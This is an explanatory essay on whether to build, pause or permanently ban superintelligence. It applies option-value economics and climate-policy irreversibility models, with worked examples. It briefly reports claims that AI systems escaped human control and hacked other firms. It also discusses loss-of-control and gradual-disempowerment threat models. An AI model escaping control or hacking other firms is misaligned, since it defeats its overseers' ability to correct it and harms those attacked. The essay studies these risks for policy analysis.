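# Irreversibility and option value in the choice to build, pause or permanently ban superintelligence

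## The three courses of action and why each may be hard to undo

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built it, but several of the largest AI companies are trying to, and people are publicly debating whether they should continue, pause or stop permanently. Much of the debate is about mistakes that nobody could correct. People might lose control of a superintelligence for good, or they might ban one that would have cured most diseases and later be unable to lift the ban.

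As of December 2026, AI development is speeding up. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) put the pace at Anthropic, a leading developer, at twice the previous year's. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, lists Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta as companies that have acknowledged AI systems escaping human control and hacking into other firms. The US Congress has passed little law on the subject, though that may change when Democrats take over both chambers in January.

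People define "superintelligence" differently, which affects what a prohibition would cover. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), a press release from the campaigning nonprofit the Future of Life Institute, defines it as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of their bill in the US Congress, sets a much lower threshold. It includes any system that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so, as well as any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. An AI as good as a competent professional at most desk work might fall under their bill. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026), an Associated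 Press article, reports that President Trump told the United Nations in September that "super intelligence" would be the new name for artificial intelligence in general, which would extend the term to systems that have existed for decades.

### Who asks for what

Going ahead means developing superintelligence without a deliberate long halt, though it can include safety work, regulation and short delays. An indefinite pause is a halt with no end date that its makers intend to lift if stated conditions are met. A permanent ban is one that its makers intend never to lift and design to be hard for their successors to repeal.

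Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants to go ahead at a controlled pace. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the chance of disaster depends on how people build AI rather than being fixed, so they have to ask how to build it as well as whether to. The essay sets out five principles for legislation, and Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, quotes Amodei's concession that nobody can reduce the risks "to precisely zero". Some safety experts consider the plan inadequate and told Common Dreams, in *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), that it would still allow dangerous progress. The plan does let development continue, and Amodei does not present it as a halt.

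The philosopher Nick Bostrom also favours going ahead, with most of the caution coming just before deployment. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he sums up the advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Developers would move quickly until they had a system capable enough to deploy, then hold it back while researchers tested the actual system. In many of his scenarios the delay lasts months or a few years. He bases this on a timing model that counts only the interests of people now alive, and he adds that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

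The best-known call for an indefinite pause is the Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute launched in October 2025. Its single sentence calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports going ahead. Among the first to sign were Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most prominent AI scientists, along with people who agree on little else, such as Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice. In a US poll that the institute released at the same time, 64% of respondents wanted no superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and 5% supported the existing unregulated development. The Statement contains no rule for deciding when scientists have reached a consensus, or how much public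 support counts as strong.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want an indefinite pause, probably a very long one, rather than a permanent ban. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* calls for a global ban on advanced AI, covering the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms. Bostrom notes that the treaty they propose is of unlimited duration, but this means only that it has no expiry date. *Can a monitoring regime last forever?*, a page on the book's website, begins its answer with, "No. Some other off-ramp will be needed." With enough time, they argue, researchers would probably find much cheaper ways of making AI, or some rogue group would get round the ban. They also guess that holding humanity at its present level of competence would take draconian control over what people think and do, and they believe humanity's descendants deserve to explore the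 stars and become whatever they wish. Their plan is to use the pause to raise human intelligence through biotechnology, until researchers are able enough to make the move to superintelligence safely on the first attempt. Malo Bourgon, who argues for an international agreement to stop development, likewise said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that it would be great to build a superintelligence at some point.

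Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, said on the podcast The Great Simplification (2026), "A pause is not enough. It has to be a permanent ban." He holds that nobody can control a general superintelligence, however long they work at it, so more time would not make it safe to build one. He would still allow narrow systems, including ones that are superhuman at a single task such as finding a cure for a specific disease, and he expects most of the economic benefit to come from those.

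Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a bill that combines a ban with a pause. It would permanently prohibit superintelligence, with prison terms of up to 20 years for some violations, and a new federal agency would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence that was built. It would also pause work on the most advanced AI of other kinds, but only until the agency had safety rules in place. The sponsors want the United States to seek international agreements to do the same. Cappelletti reported that the bill is unlikely to pass Congress, but Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, found that lawmakers in Britain are also pursuing a ban.

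### Reading the exit terms

Most of what the public hears described as a ban on superintelligence is a conditional pause. Shapira's *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball* presents a debate titled "Should We BAN Superintelligence?", but the motion Tegmark and Ball debated was a ban until the Statement's two conditions hold. Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, urges governments in RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late* to prevent superintelligence "outright", but then cites the conditional Statement, which he signed. In the Statement's own press release, Max Tegmark, the institute's president, says that "experts want to ban it", while the computer scientist Stuart Russell, another signatory, says "This is not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense." Even Ralston (2026), in the bluntly titled *Stop!*, asks AI developers to stop only until they have clear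 evidence of safety.

Support for "a ban" on superintelligence is poor evidence of support for a permanent one. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer who endorsed the Sanders–Casar bill in a personal capacity, called a ban "a positive change for the foreseeable future", which doesn't explain why a ban should be permanent.

It is more useful to sort the proposals by what would end the halt, and who would have to act to end it, than by their labels. Some halts end by themselves. Bostrom describes a developer that is ahead of its rivals and uses part of its lead to take extra precautions. That pause expires when a competitor catches up, whether or not anybody is satisfied about safety. Other halts continue until somebody deliberately ends them. Sanders introduced a separate bill of this kind in March 2026, a moratorium on new AI data centers. The text, as published by the U.S. Senate (2026),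 ties the moratorium to the enactment of a law that "safeguards the public from the dangers of artificial intelligence". But according to the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*, the moratorium stays until Congress passes a law that "expressly terminates" it, so even a thorough safety law would leave it in force if it lacked that clause.

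Conditional pauses fall between those extremes, but they become permanent if their conditions can never be met. If Yampolskiy is right that nobody can ever control a superintelligence, an honest scientific consensus that developers will build one "safely and controllably" would never form. The Statement's prohibition would then last forever without anyone having chosen a permanent ban. Many signatories would presumably accept that result, although they signed a conditional prohibition.

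### Irreversibility as a matter of degree

A step is irreversible if nobody can undo it, or if undoing it would require such a large sacrifice that nobody would do it. Most real cases are of the second kind, and the sacrifice required varies, so some steps are more irreversible than others.

Human extinction is the hardest outcome to undo, and loss of control to a hostile system comes close. "If we lose control, we may never recover it," Ralston writes. Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, describes a slower route in Keep The Future Human's *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?* (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across most tasks). Companies adopt AI because their competitors have. A chief executive starts taking advice from an AI system for this reason, finds the advice good, and takes more of it, until the human part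 of the job is clicking "yes, go ahead". Each step is sensible for the person taking it. By the end of the process, an off switch would still exist, but using it would do too much harm. Aguirre expects that people could no more turn these systems off than they could turn off the internet or capitalism.

This is a forecast, and Aguirre considers it the more pleasant outcome. If it is accurate, the outcome is also less final than extinction, because a society can end its dependence on something over decades and at great expense, if people can still choose to.

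A permanent ban could also be hard to undo, even though a legislature can repeal its own statutes and the word "permanently" in an ordinary American law would not bind a later Congress. Bostrom worries that a tightly enforced international prohibition, which would leave no country where AI development could continue, might become a permanent renunciation of the technology. Yudkowsky and Soares worry instead that any ban will eventually fail because someone will build superintelligence despite it. Both could be right about different bans. But a breach would be a poor substitute for repeal, because the world would get the technology from whoever was least willing to wait, without having decided that it was ready.

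Bostrom doubts that the makers of an indefinite pause could count on lifting it, even though their intention to do so should make it the easiest of the three courses to reverse. A moratorium that politicians sell as brief may turn into what he calls a "de facto permaban", or they may extend it repeatedly without ever declaring it permanent. This process is called entrenchment. Lifting a pause would restore the freedom to develop AI, but it would not bring back people who died in the meantime of diseases that superintelligence might have cured.

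### The ordinary case for waiting

Bostrom compares the world to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a bypass operation. The operation may kill the patient, but if it succeeds, many healthier years follow. Without it, the patient can expect to live for some months, with a small but rising daily risk of death.

Now suppose that a more skilful surgeon may join the hospital in the spring. A patient who waits can still have the operation then, knowing who will perform it, but a patient who has it today cannot undo it if the better surgeon arrives. Waiting keeps both options open, which has some value even if the patient ends up choosing what they would have chosen today. Economists call the value of being able to learn before taking an irreversible step quasi-option value. Waiting is also risky, because the patient may die before the spring. Bostrom uses the comparison to argue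 against long delays, on the grounds that everyone alive is already dying of something. Someone who thinks that nearly all of today's surgeon's patients die will take the same comparison as a reason to wait.

The case for waiting depends on the operation still being available in the spring. Suppose instead that the hospital will disband its heart team if enough patients postpone, and that nobody will be able to reassemble it. Waiting then endangers the choice it was supposed to protect, so the patient can no longer treat it as the safe thing to do while deciding.

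Halting the development of superintelligence may be hard to undo, although the usual advice to keep one's options open assumes that holding back can always be reversed. A loosely enforced halt would be easy to lift, but development could continue in secret or in the least cooperative countries. Preventing that would require inspectors and agreements among rival powers, and the institutions set up for this might remain even after the conditions for ending them had been met.

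## Calculating the value of keeping a choice open

Economists first calculated the value of keeping a choice open, the heart patient's reason for waiting, when they were studying land use. A planner deciding whether to develop a tract of wilderness would usually replace each uncertain future benefit with its expected value, the average of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities, and approve the project if the total was positive. Generations of analysts used this method, and Fisher (1997) acknowledges in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* having been one of them.

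*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) showed that this method can make an irreversible project look better than it is, because it ignores the value of learning more before deciding. Claude Henry published a similar argument the same year. Arrow and Fisher called the value of learning quasi-option value to distinguish it from an older kind of option value, which depends on people's dislike of risk and can be negative.

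### A decision in two periods

Michael Hanemann later restated the argument in clearer notation, which Fisher and Hanemann (1989) also use in *Option Value*. A chooser can take an irreversible step, here building superintelligence, in either of two periods. The variable d₁ is 1 if the chooser builds in the first period and 0 otherwise, and d₂ is defined the same way for the second period. Building can't be undone, so choosing d₁ = 1 settles both periods.

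B₁(d₁) is the benefit in the first period, which the chooser knows in advance. B₂(d₁ + d₂, θ) is the benefit in the second period. This benefit depends on whether superintelligence exists by then and on θ, a fact the chooser does not yet know, such as whether the system would be safe.

Suppose the chooser will learn θ between the two periods. Then not building at first is worth

V̂(0) = B₁(0) + E[max{B₂(0, θ), B₂(1, θ)}]

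where E stands for the expected value and max for the larger of the two amounts in the braces. The chooser finds out what θ is and picks the better course, and V̂(0) averages over the results of those informed choices. If no information is coming, not building at first is worth

V*(0) = B₁(0) + max{E[B₂(0, θ)], E[B₂(1, θ)]}

The order of the two operations has changed. This chooser has to compare two averages and commit to one of them for every possible θ. Building at once is worth the same with or without learning, because it leaves no decision for the information to improve:

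V̂(1) = V*(1) = B₁(1) + E[B₂(1, θ)]

Quasi-option value is the difference that learning makes to someone who has not built:

QOV = V̂(0) − V*(0)

This difference can never be negative, because an informed chooser can always ignore the information and do what an uninformed one would have done, and so does at least as well on average. Mäler and Fisher prove this in *Environment, Uncertainty, and Option Values* using Jensen's inequality, a theorem about averages. The difference is above zero whenever the information might lead to a better choice.

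The proof does not require the chooser to be cautious. A risk-neutral chooser, who cares only about the average result, would pay up to 50 for an even chance of winning 100. Even this chooser gains from learning, because learning raises the average.

The result also explains why irreversibility matters. *Are the Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Henry-Hanemann Option Values Equivalent?* (Aslaksen and Synnestvedt, 2004) repeats Hanemann's point that quasi-option value is the value of information to someone who has waited, minus its value to someone who has gone ahead. When the step is irreversible, the amount subtracted is zero. If people could switch off a bad superintelligence without loss, those who had built it would benefit from the information as much as those who had waited, so waiting would have no advantage. If they could switch it off only with some loss, waiting would have some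 of the advantage.

### A worked example

Suppose that never building superintelligence is worth 0, building a safe one is worth 100 and building an unsafe one is worth −100. Assume also that there is a 30% chance it would be unsafe and, for now, that delay has no downside.

Building now is worth 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 100 = 40. Building later is worth the same to a chooser who expects to learn nothing, so V*(0) = 40.

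Now suppose that a perfect safety test will become available between the periods. The system has a 70% chance of passing, in which case the chooser builds it and gets 100, and a 30% chance of failing, in which case the chooser leaves it unbuilt and gets 0. Waiting is therefore worth 70, and quasi-option value is 70 − 40 = 30. All of this value comes from the 30% chance that the test stops the chooser from building an unsafe system and losing 100.

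This chooser thinks superintelligence is a good bet and would rather build it today than never have it, but waiting is better still. Someone can therefore support building it eventually and also have a strong reason to hold off for now.

The amount depends on how uncertain the chooser is.

| Chance that the system is unsafe | Building now | Waiting for a perfect test | Quasi-option value |
|---|---|---|---|
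| 1% | 98 | 99 | 1 |
| 30% | 40 | 70 | 30 |
| 50% | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 60% | −20 | 40 | 40 |
| 99% | −98 | 1 | 1 |

Above 50%, a chooser who could not learn more would never build, so the test is valuable because it can reveal which systems are safe. Quasi-option value peaks in the middle and falls towards both ends. *Dixit-Pindyck and Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry Option Concepts in a Finance Framework* (2015) describes the same tent shape for an ordinary investment whose price varies.

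People who are nearly certain, in either direction, gain almost nothing from further information. The pessimist in the last row prefers waiting to building by a margin of 99, but 98 of that is the expected loss avoided by not building. A permanent ban would avoid the same loss, leaving only 1 as the value of keeping the choice open.

A permanent ban never does better than waiting in this table, since it is worth 0 in every row. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a handbook on cost-benefit analysis, explains why with the example of a forest that a government could convert to farmland. Waiting preserves the forest for now, and the government can still choose to preserve it later, so waiting gives the government everything a commitment to preserve would. The same reasoning favors an indefinite pause over a permanent ban, provided the pause costs no more to maintain and is no more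 likely to be breached.

### Does the amount matter in practice?

Even a small quasi-option value can change which land-use plan is best. Mäler and Fisher describe a study of Khao Yai National Park in Thailand, which compared plans for four plots of land over three periods. One set of plans used expected values throughout, and the other allowed for what planners would learn at the start of each period, for instance about the returns from tourism. Quasi-option value was only 1.6% of the total value, but the plan that allowed for learning preserved an inner plot that the expected-value plan developed, which would have halved the local parkland.

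Fisher and Hanemann worked through a partly hypothetical case about a wild relative of corn that grows in the mountains of western Mexico. Breeders might use it to produce a perennial crop if its habitat survives. The expected future benefit was $3.111 billion from developing the land and only $0.763 billion from preserving it, yet quasi-option value was still $0.328 billion. The planner should therefore develop the land at once only if doing so brings in at least $0.328 billion more in the present period than preserving it. A planner who ignored learning would develop it for any present advantage.

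However, the OECD chapter also reports a study of forests in Costa Rica, by Erwin Bulte and colleagues, in which quasi-option value justified some extra conservation but mattered much less than getting the ordinary valuations right. The same could easily be true of superintelligence. People disagree so widely about how likely and how bad a disaster would be that changing those two estimates can change the answer more than any allowance for learning.

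### Tests that make mistakes

No safety test of a superintelligence is likely to be perfect. Suppose that the test passes 90% of safe systems and 20% of unsafe ones. The four possible results have these probabilities:

| | Passes | Fails |
|---|---|---|
| Safe (70%) | 63% | 7% |
| Unsafe (30%) | 6% | 24% |

If the system passes, the chance that it is safe rises from 70% to about 91% (63 out of 69), and the chooser builds it. If it fails, the chance drops to about 23% (7 out of 31), and the chooser does not build it. Waiting is then worth 0.63 × 100 − 0.06 × 100 = 57, and quasi-option value falls from 30 to 17.

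Of the missing 13, the chooser loses 7 by turning down safe systems that fail the test and 6 by building unsafe ones that pass.

*Quasi-Option Value* (Graham-Tomasi, 1993) sets out the general rule that if one source of information amounts to another with noise added, it can never be worth more than the cleaner source, whatever the chooser's attitude to risk. The noisier source can even be worth nothing. For example, a test might still pass 90% of safe systems but also pass 80% of unsafe ones. A system that fails is now slightly more likely to be safe than unsafe, by 7 to 6, so a chooser who relies on expected values builds it anyway. The test is informative but doesn't change the decision, so waiting is worth 40, the same as building now, and quasi-option value is zero.

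A test also needs to be better when the stakes are higher. An unsafe superintelligence that caused human extinction might be far worse than a safe one would be good. If the bad outcome is valued at −1,000 instead of −100, building now is worth −230, so a chooser who could learn nothing would never build. With a perfect test, waiting is worth 70. With the test that wrongly passes 20% of unsafe systems, waiting is worth 0.63 × 100 − 0.06 × 1,000 = 3. That test was quite useful when the losses were moderate, but it is nearly worthless here because the chooser can hardly trust a pass. This is a problem for anyone who argues for a pause on the grounds that the stakes are enormous and research will soon produce some sort of safety test, because higher stakes require a better test before a pass justifies building.

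### Counting what the delay costs

Suppose now that waiting, which so far has lost nothing, lowers the value of the outcome by 10, whatever the chooser does afterwards. Waiting for the perfect test is then worth 60 instead of 70, which is still 20 more than building now.

Quasi-option value is still 30, because the cost of 10 falls equally on the chooser who learns and the one who waits and learns nothing, leaving the difference between them unchanged. The position of the chooser who learns nothing drops from 40 to 30.

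The net gain of 20 is the real option value, also called the Dixit–Pindyck option value after Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck, the economists who developed the idea to study when a firm should pay for something it could not sell again, such as a specialised factory. It measures how much better the firm can do if it can act now or later, learning in the meantime, than if it must act now or never. In *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, Traeger (2014) distinguishes quasi-option value, which is the value of learning for someone who has postponed, from real option value, which is the net value of postponing for someone who will learn.

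Fisher argued in 1997 that real option value and quasi-option value were equivalent. In *The Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry option values are not equivalent*, Mensink and Requate (2003) found flaws in his proof and split real option value into quasi-option value and the effect of postponement alone. In the example, these are 30 and −10.

Dixit and Pindyck's widget factory example shows the same gap. The factory costs 1,600 to build and makes one widget a period. A widget sells for 200 now, and from the next period it will sell for either 100 or 300 forever, with equal probability. At an interest rate of 10%, building now is worth 600, committing today to build next period is worth 545, and waiting to see the new price before deciding is worth 773. After rounding, quasi-option value is 227 and real option value is 173. The difference is what the firm loses by starting a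 period late.

### Why a positive value does not settle the matter

The prospect of learning something important about superintelligence is not enough to show that people should wait. Quasi-option value is positive whenever useful information is on the way, however much value the delay loses. If delay reduced the value of waiting by 35 in the example, waiting would be worth 70 − 35 = 35, and building now would be better by 5. Quasi-option value would still be 30, but real option value would be zero, because nobody has to use an option to postpone.

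Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, found this confusion in the work of the economist Myrick Freeman. Freeman had concluded that quasi-option value could be negative, but he had actually calculated the net benefit of holding off, which can be positive or negative. Fisher and Hanemann agreed that an irreversible step may be the right one. They quote Arrow and Fisher's original article, which says that irreversibility reduces a project's benefits and that these are then "balanced against costs in the usual way".

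People can also make the opposite mistake. If delay causes no loss, building now has a net present value of 40 compared with never building, and the quasi-option value is 30. Someone who compared only those two numbers would build at once, although waiting is worth 70. The comparison leaves out the value of being able to build later even without new information, which Traeger calls the simple option value and which is 40 here. His rule is to add the simple option value to the quasi-option value, which gives 70 here, and to act now only if the net present value is higher.

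Traeger's working paper, *What's the Option?* (2013), illustrates the rule with a project that costs 1 and pays either 4 or 0, with equal probability. Doing it now has an expected value of 1. If a benefit of 1 in the next period is worth β today, the simple option value is β and the quasi-option value is half of β. Postponing is worth the sum of the two, so it is better than acting now if β is above two thirds. For a less patient chooser with a β of 0.6, the sum is only 0.9, so the project should go ahead now even though waiting would reveal its payoff.

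Quasi-option value can also be double counted. It corrects an analysis that ignored learning, and the OECD chapter warns against treating it as one more benefit to add to the list. A comparison of 60 for waiting with 40 for building now already includes the value of learning, so adding another 30 to the 60 would count it twice.

When building now is better than never building, quasi-option value is the largest loss from delay that a chooser should accept. In the example, the limit is 30 for the perfect test and 17 for the imperfect one, so a delay that causes a loss of 10 leaves a net gain of 7 with the imperfect test. Bostrom's objection that people will die while the world waits is about the size of this loss. Even if the information is as valuable as advocates of a pause believe, the loss from waiting for it could be greater.

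### What the argument needs

Waiting has this kind of value only if the chooser has a real chance of learning something relevant, the later decision depends on what they learn, and the present choice leaves that decision open.

If nobody will ever be able to tell whether a superintelligence is safe before building it, V̂(0) equals V*(0), and a pause of any length has no quasi-option value. There might still be other good reasons not to build. Arrow and Fisher also assume in their model that the information arrives whether or not anyone takes the irreversible step. Fisher and Hanemann accept that the case for doing some building is stronger when people can learn only by building.

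Evidence gained by waiting is valuable only if it can change the decision. Suppose that the test is perfect and delay causes no loss, but governments under pressure from their rivals build half of the systems that fail. Waiting is then worth 55, not 70. If they build every system regardless of the result, waiting is worth 40, the same as building at once. If they refuse every system regardless of the result, it is worth 0, which is worse than building now. An advocate of a pause therefore has to estimate what safety research will discover, and also explain who will act on the findings and why different findings would lead them to act differently.

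The proof that learning favours holding off applies to an all-or-nothing choice, but AI developers can also take smaller steps, such as training a somewhat more capable system. According to Hanemann's *Information and the concept of option value*, some of the conclusions change when the chooser can take a partial step. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* reports that the prospect of learning favours flexibility in more cases than economists had generally recognised, though not in all. One exception is when people are very unwilling to accept less in one period in return for more in another. The two-period example is therefore better evidence about a decision to build superintelligence outright than about each small advance towards it.

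Finally, the chooser must still be able to build later, just as the heart patient needs the surgical team to be available in the spring. The 70 in the example comes entirely from building when the system passes, so a pause that nobody could lift would be worth 0, however much people learned during it.

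## When holding back is also irreversible

The two-period model assumes that building superintelligence is permanent and that a decision not to build it can be reversed later without loss. Climate economists could not make the second assumption, because cutting emissions also involves commitments that people cannot undo. In the 1990s they began to study choices in which both options are hard to reverse.

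### Two irreversibilities that pull in opposite directions

A government that limits carbon emissions makes power companies fit new equipment and scrap old machines. They can't recover that spending if climate change turns out to be mild, which is a reason to wait for better evidence. But greenhouse gases stay in the air for a very long time and some of the damage is permanent, which is a reason to act early. In *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, Pindyck (1998) calls the spending a sunk cost and the averted damage a "sunk benefit". An ordinary cost-benefit analysis ignores how both affect timing. Ignoring the effect of the sunk cost biases the analysis toward the policy, while ignoring that of the sunk benefit biases it against the policy. Pindyck thinks that which bias is larger probably depends on the nature and extent of the uncertainty.

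A pause on AI is the counterpart of the emissions policy. Its irreversible harms include the deaths that earlier cures would have prevented, and its irreversible benefit is any permanent disaster it prevents. The word "waiting" can mislead because it meant putting off the operation for the heart patient but usually means continuing to emit in climate economics. The same theory can therefore count against a restriction.

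Pindyck (2001), in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, gives the example of a policy that would end emissions of 300,000 tons a year at a cost of $2 billion, all of it sunk. The pollution now does $20 of damage per ton per year. In ten years that figure will become either $10 or $30, with equal probability, and then stay there. On average the policy would prevent $2.5 billion of damage, so by an ordinary analysis it should be adopted at once.

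The government could instead wait ten years and adopt the policy only if the damage turns out to be $30. This saves $1.330 billion, which is the $2 billion now minus the discounted value of a 50% chance of paying it later. The extra pollution does $1.243 billion of damage. Waiting is better by $87 million, but small changes to the example can make it better to adopt the policy now.

| | Saved by holding off ($ billion) | Lost by holding off ($ billion) | Better course |
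|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 1.330 | 1.243 | Hold off |
| Pollution decays at 1% a year, not 2% | 1.330 | 1.492 | Act now |
| Damage will be $0 or $40, not $10 or $30 | 1.330 | 0.824 | Hold off |
| Government can recover 90% of the cost | 0.726 | 0.824 | Act now |

The last row matters most for a pause. A government should be more willing to start a restriction that it can largely undo. In this example, it should act now if it could later recover more than about 75% of the cost. Anyone who wants an early pause therefore has a reason to make it easy to lift.

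In the row with the wider range of damage, the average is still $20 and the worst case is worse, yet the argument for holding off is much stronger. In the bad case, the government eventually adopts the policy anyway. It would regret having acted early only in the mild case, and would regret it more the milder that case was. Pindyck calls this a "good news principle". The principle depends on the policy still working in ten years, when more pollution has built up. A pause that began after someone had built an unsafe superintelligence might achieve nothing. The principle therefore applies better to starting a pause while AI is well short of superintelligence than to allowing the final step.

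In Pindyck's 1998 model the government can act at any time, and it never stops learning. It should act once the damage per ton reaches the level that an ordinary analysis would require, multiplied by

γ / (γ − 1), where γ = ½ + √(¼ + 2r/σ²)

Here r is the discount rate and σ measures how much the damage figure fluctuates from year to year. This version of the formula assumes no upward or downward trend in the damage. With a discount rate of 4%, the threshold for acting is $16 a ton under the ordinary analysis. Fluctuations of 20% a year double that to $32, and fluctuations of 40% raise it to about $60.

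More uncertainty always means more delay in this model, because adopting the policy commits society to permanent emissions cuts, whereas waiting another year adds only that year's emissions. Pindyck concedes that assuming all of the policy's costs are sunk may be extreme.

### Which irreversibility matters

Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, describes the same tension as a choice between emitting too much and investing too much in pollution control. In *Learning and stock effects in environmental regulation* (1996), Kolstad simulated the economy and the climate together and found that the build-up of greenhouse gases had no significant effect on the best policy, while the sunk cost of pollution control had a small one. Dijkstra and van Soest (2003), in *Environmental Uncertainty and Irreversible Investments in Abatement Technology*, take this to suggest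 that only wasted investment is worth worrying about.

Kolstad's way of representing environmental irreversibility explains this result. Pommeret and Prieur (2009) point out in *Double Irreversibility and Environmental Policy Design* that the model lets people stop emitting but does not let emissions fall below zero, so nobody can remove what is already in the air. This limit matters only if bad news would make people want negative emissions, and in the simulation it never did. They only wanted to emit less, which they could still do. After good news, however, they were left with equipment they wished they had not bought.

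An irreversibility therefore matters only if it would block a choice that someone would later want to make. For example, a power station's filter can matter to the timing of a policy even if gas that stays in the air for centuries does not.

Other models reach different results. Narain and Fisher's *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Global Warming* (1999) defines irreversible gas as gas that does not decay, and cites an estimate that 13–18% of emitted carbon dioxide remains in the atmosphere for several thousand years. In their model, the build-up of gas has a stronger effect than sunk investment. Pommeret and Prieur keep Kolstad's limit on emissions but treat investment differently, and in their calibrated model a society that ignores both irreversibilities pollutes too much. Sims's *Opposing Irreversibilities and Tipping Point Uncertainty* notes that the sunk costs and political inflexibility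 of policies often have the larger effect. That finding comes from climate models and their numbers, and there is little reason to expect the same balance for AI.

Kolstad's test can be applied to AI, though. In the earlier example, a safe superintelligence is worth 100, an unsafe one is worth −100 and the chance that it is unsafe is 30%, so building now is worth 40. If people could undo an unsafe system without loss, building would be worth 70, so permanence lowers its value by 30. A permanent ban is worth 0, while one that people could lift after a perfect safety test would be worth 70, so permanence lowers the ban's value by 70. If an unsafe system were instead worth −1,000, permanence would lower the value of building by 300 and the value of the ban still by 70.

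Someone as sure of disaster as Yampolskiy loses nothing if a ban is permanent, because he would never want to lift it, and someone equally sure that superintelligence would be safe loses nothing if building it can't be undone. Most people are less certain, so both kinds of irreversibility matter to them. Kolstad's simulation also suggests that a temporary carbon tax may be better than a permanent one because it leaves more flexibility, as a pause does compared with a permanent ban.

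### When learning favours less caution

Economists use the term "irreversibility effect" for cases where the prospect of learning more makes people take less of an irreversible step now. The effect can fail when the choice is not all-or-nothing. In 1980 Larry Epstein showed that early work had relied on special cases, and he set out conditions under which the effect holds and others under which it reverses.

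The prospect of learning can also lead people to take more of an irreversible action now, rather than less, because they expect to manage better later. Suppose that the atmosphere can safely take either 4 or 12 more units of emissions, with equal probability, and that exceeding the limit would be a disaster. People want to emit in each of two periods, and within a period each extra unit is worth less to them than the last. If they will never learn the limit, they must keep the total to 4, so they emit 2 in each period. If they will learn it between the periods, they should emit more than 2 in the first, even though they can't take the extra emissions back, because the limit may turn out to be 12.

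Ulph and Ulph (1997), in *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning*, found that even the simplest model of global warming meets neither of Epstein's sets of conditions. They then adapted an empirical model of the climate and the economy. For most of the values they tried, people should have cut emissions less now if they expected better information than if they did not.

Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) found that expected scientific progress justifies earlier prevention only if people's prudence is more than twice their aversion to risk. Prudence here measures how much extra people save when the future becomes less certain. If u is the utility that people get from consumption, the condition is

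−u‴/u″ > 2 × (−u″/u′)

Under the utility functions that economists use most often, the fact that science is advancing is a reason to take more precautions now only for people who would accept an even chance of doubling or halving their consumption. Many cautious people would refuse that bet, so the people who most dislike risk may have no such reason.

For AI, the equivalent of emitting a little extra is training a slightly more capable system. A developer who expects much better safety tests in two years could, without contradiction, argue for training such a system now, as long as doing so could not itself cause the disaster.

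### Benefits that nobody can lose again

An irreversible benefit is a gain that cannot be lost once obtained, and it counts in favour of acting early. Demont, Wesseler and Tollens, in *Irreversible costs and benefits of transgenic crops*, describe a farmer considering a switch to genetically modified sugar beet. The switch requires a planting machine that costs €1,600 after the sale of the old one and has no resale value. The new beet will bring in either €300 or €100 more each year, with equal probability, and the farmer will know which after a year. At an interest rate of 10%, switching now is worth €400 and waiting is worth €636.

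Now suppose the government offers a €500 grant for switching this year or next, and the farmer keeps it even after going back to ordinary beet. Switching now is then worth €900, and waiting is worth €864. Each euro of irreversible benefit cancels a euro of sunk cost. If the irreversible benefits are larger than the irreversible costs, the farmer gains nothing by waiting, because there is no longer a loss to avoid.

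Wesseler (2009) argues in *The Santaniello theorem of irreversible benefits* that irreversible benefits can justify introducing a crop immediately, even if its other benefits may turn negative and even if an analysis that treated everything as reversible would reject it. If the other benefits do turn negative, the farmer can drop the crop and keep the irreversible ones.

This strengthens the case for going ahead with superintelligence. Patients it cured would stay cured even if people later switched it off, and the medical knowledge would remain. But while the farmer can always return to ordinary beet, people who lost control of a superintelligence could not abandon it after collecting the cures, and if humanity went extinct, the cures would benefit no one. Irreversible benefits therefore add most to the case for going ahead when people are likely to keep control.

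### The European moratorium on modified crops

If building superintelligence and holding back can both do permanent harm, we cannot choose between them by appealing to precaution. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that strong versions of the precautionary principle forbid every option, including doing nothing, because every option carries some risk of serious harm. They seem to give guidance only because people overlook some of the risks. Bostrom can invoke precaution against deaths from disease, and Yudkowsky and Soares against extinction. Deciding between them requires comparing how likely and how large the harms are.

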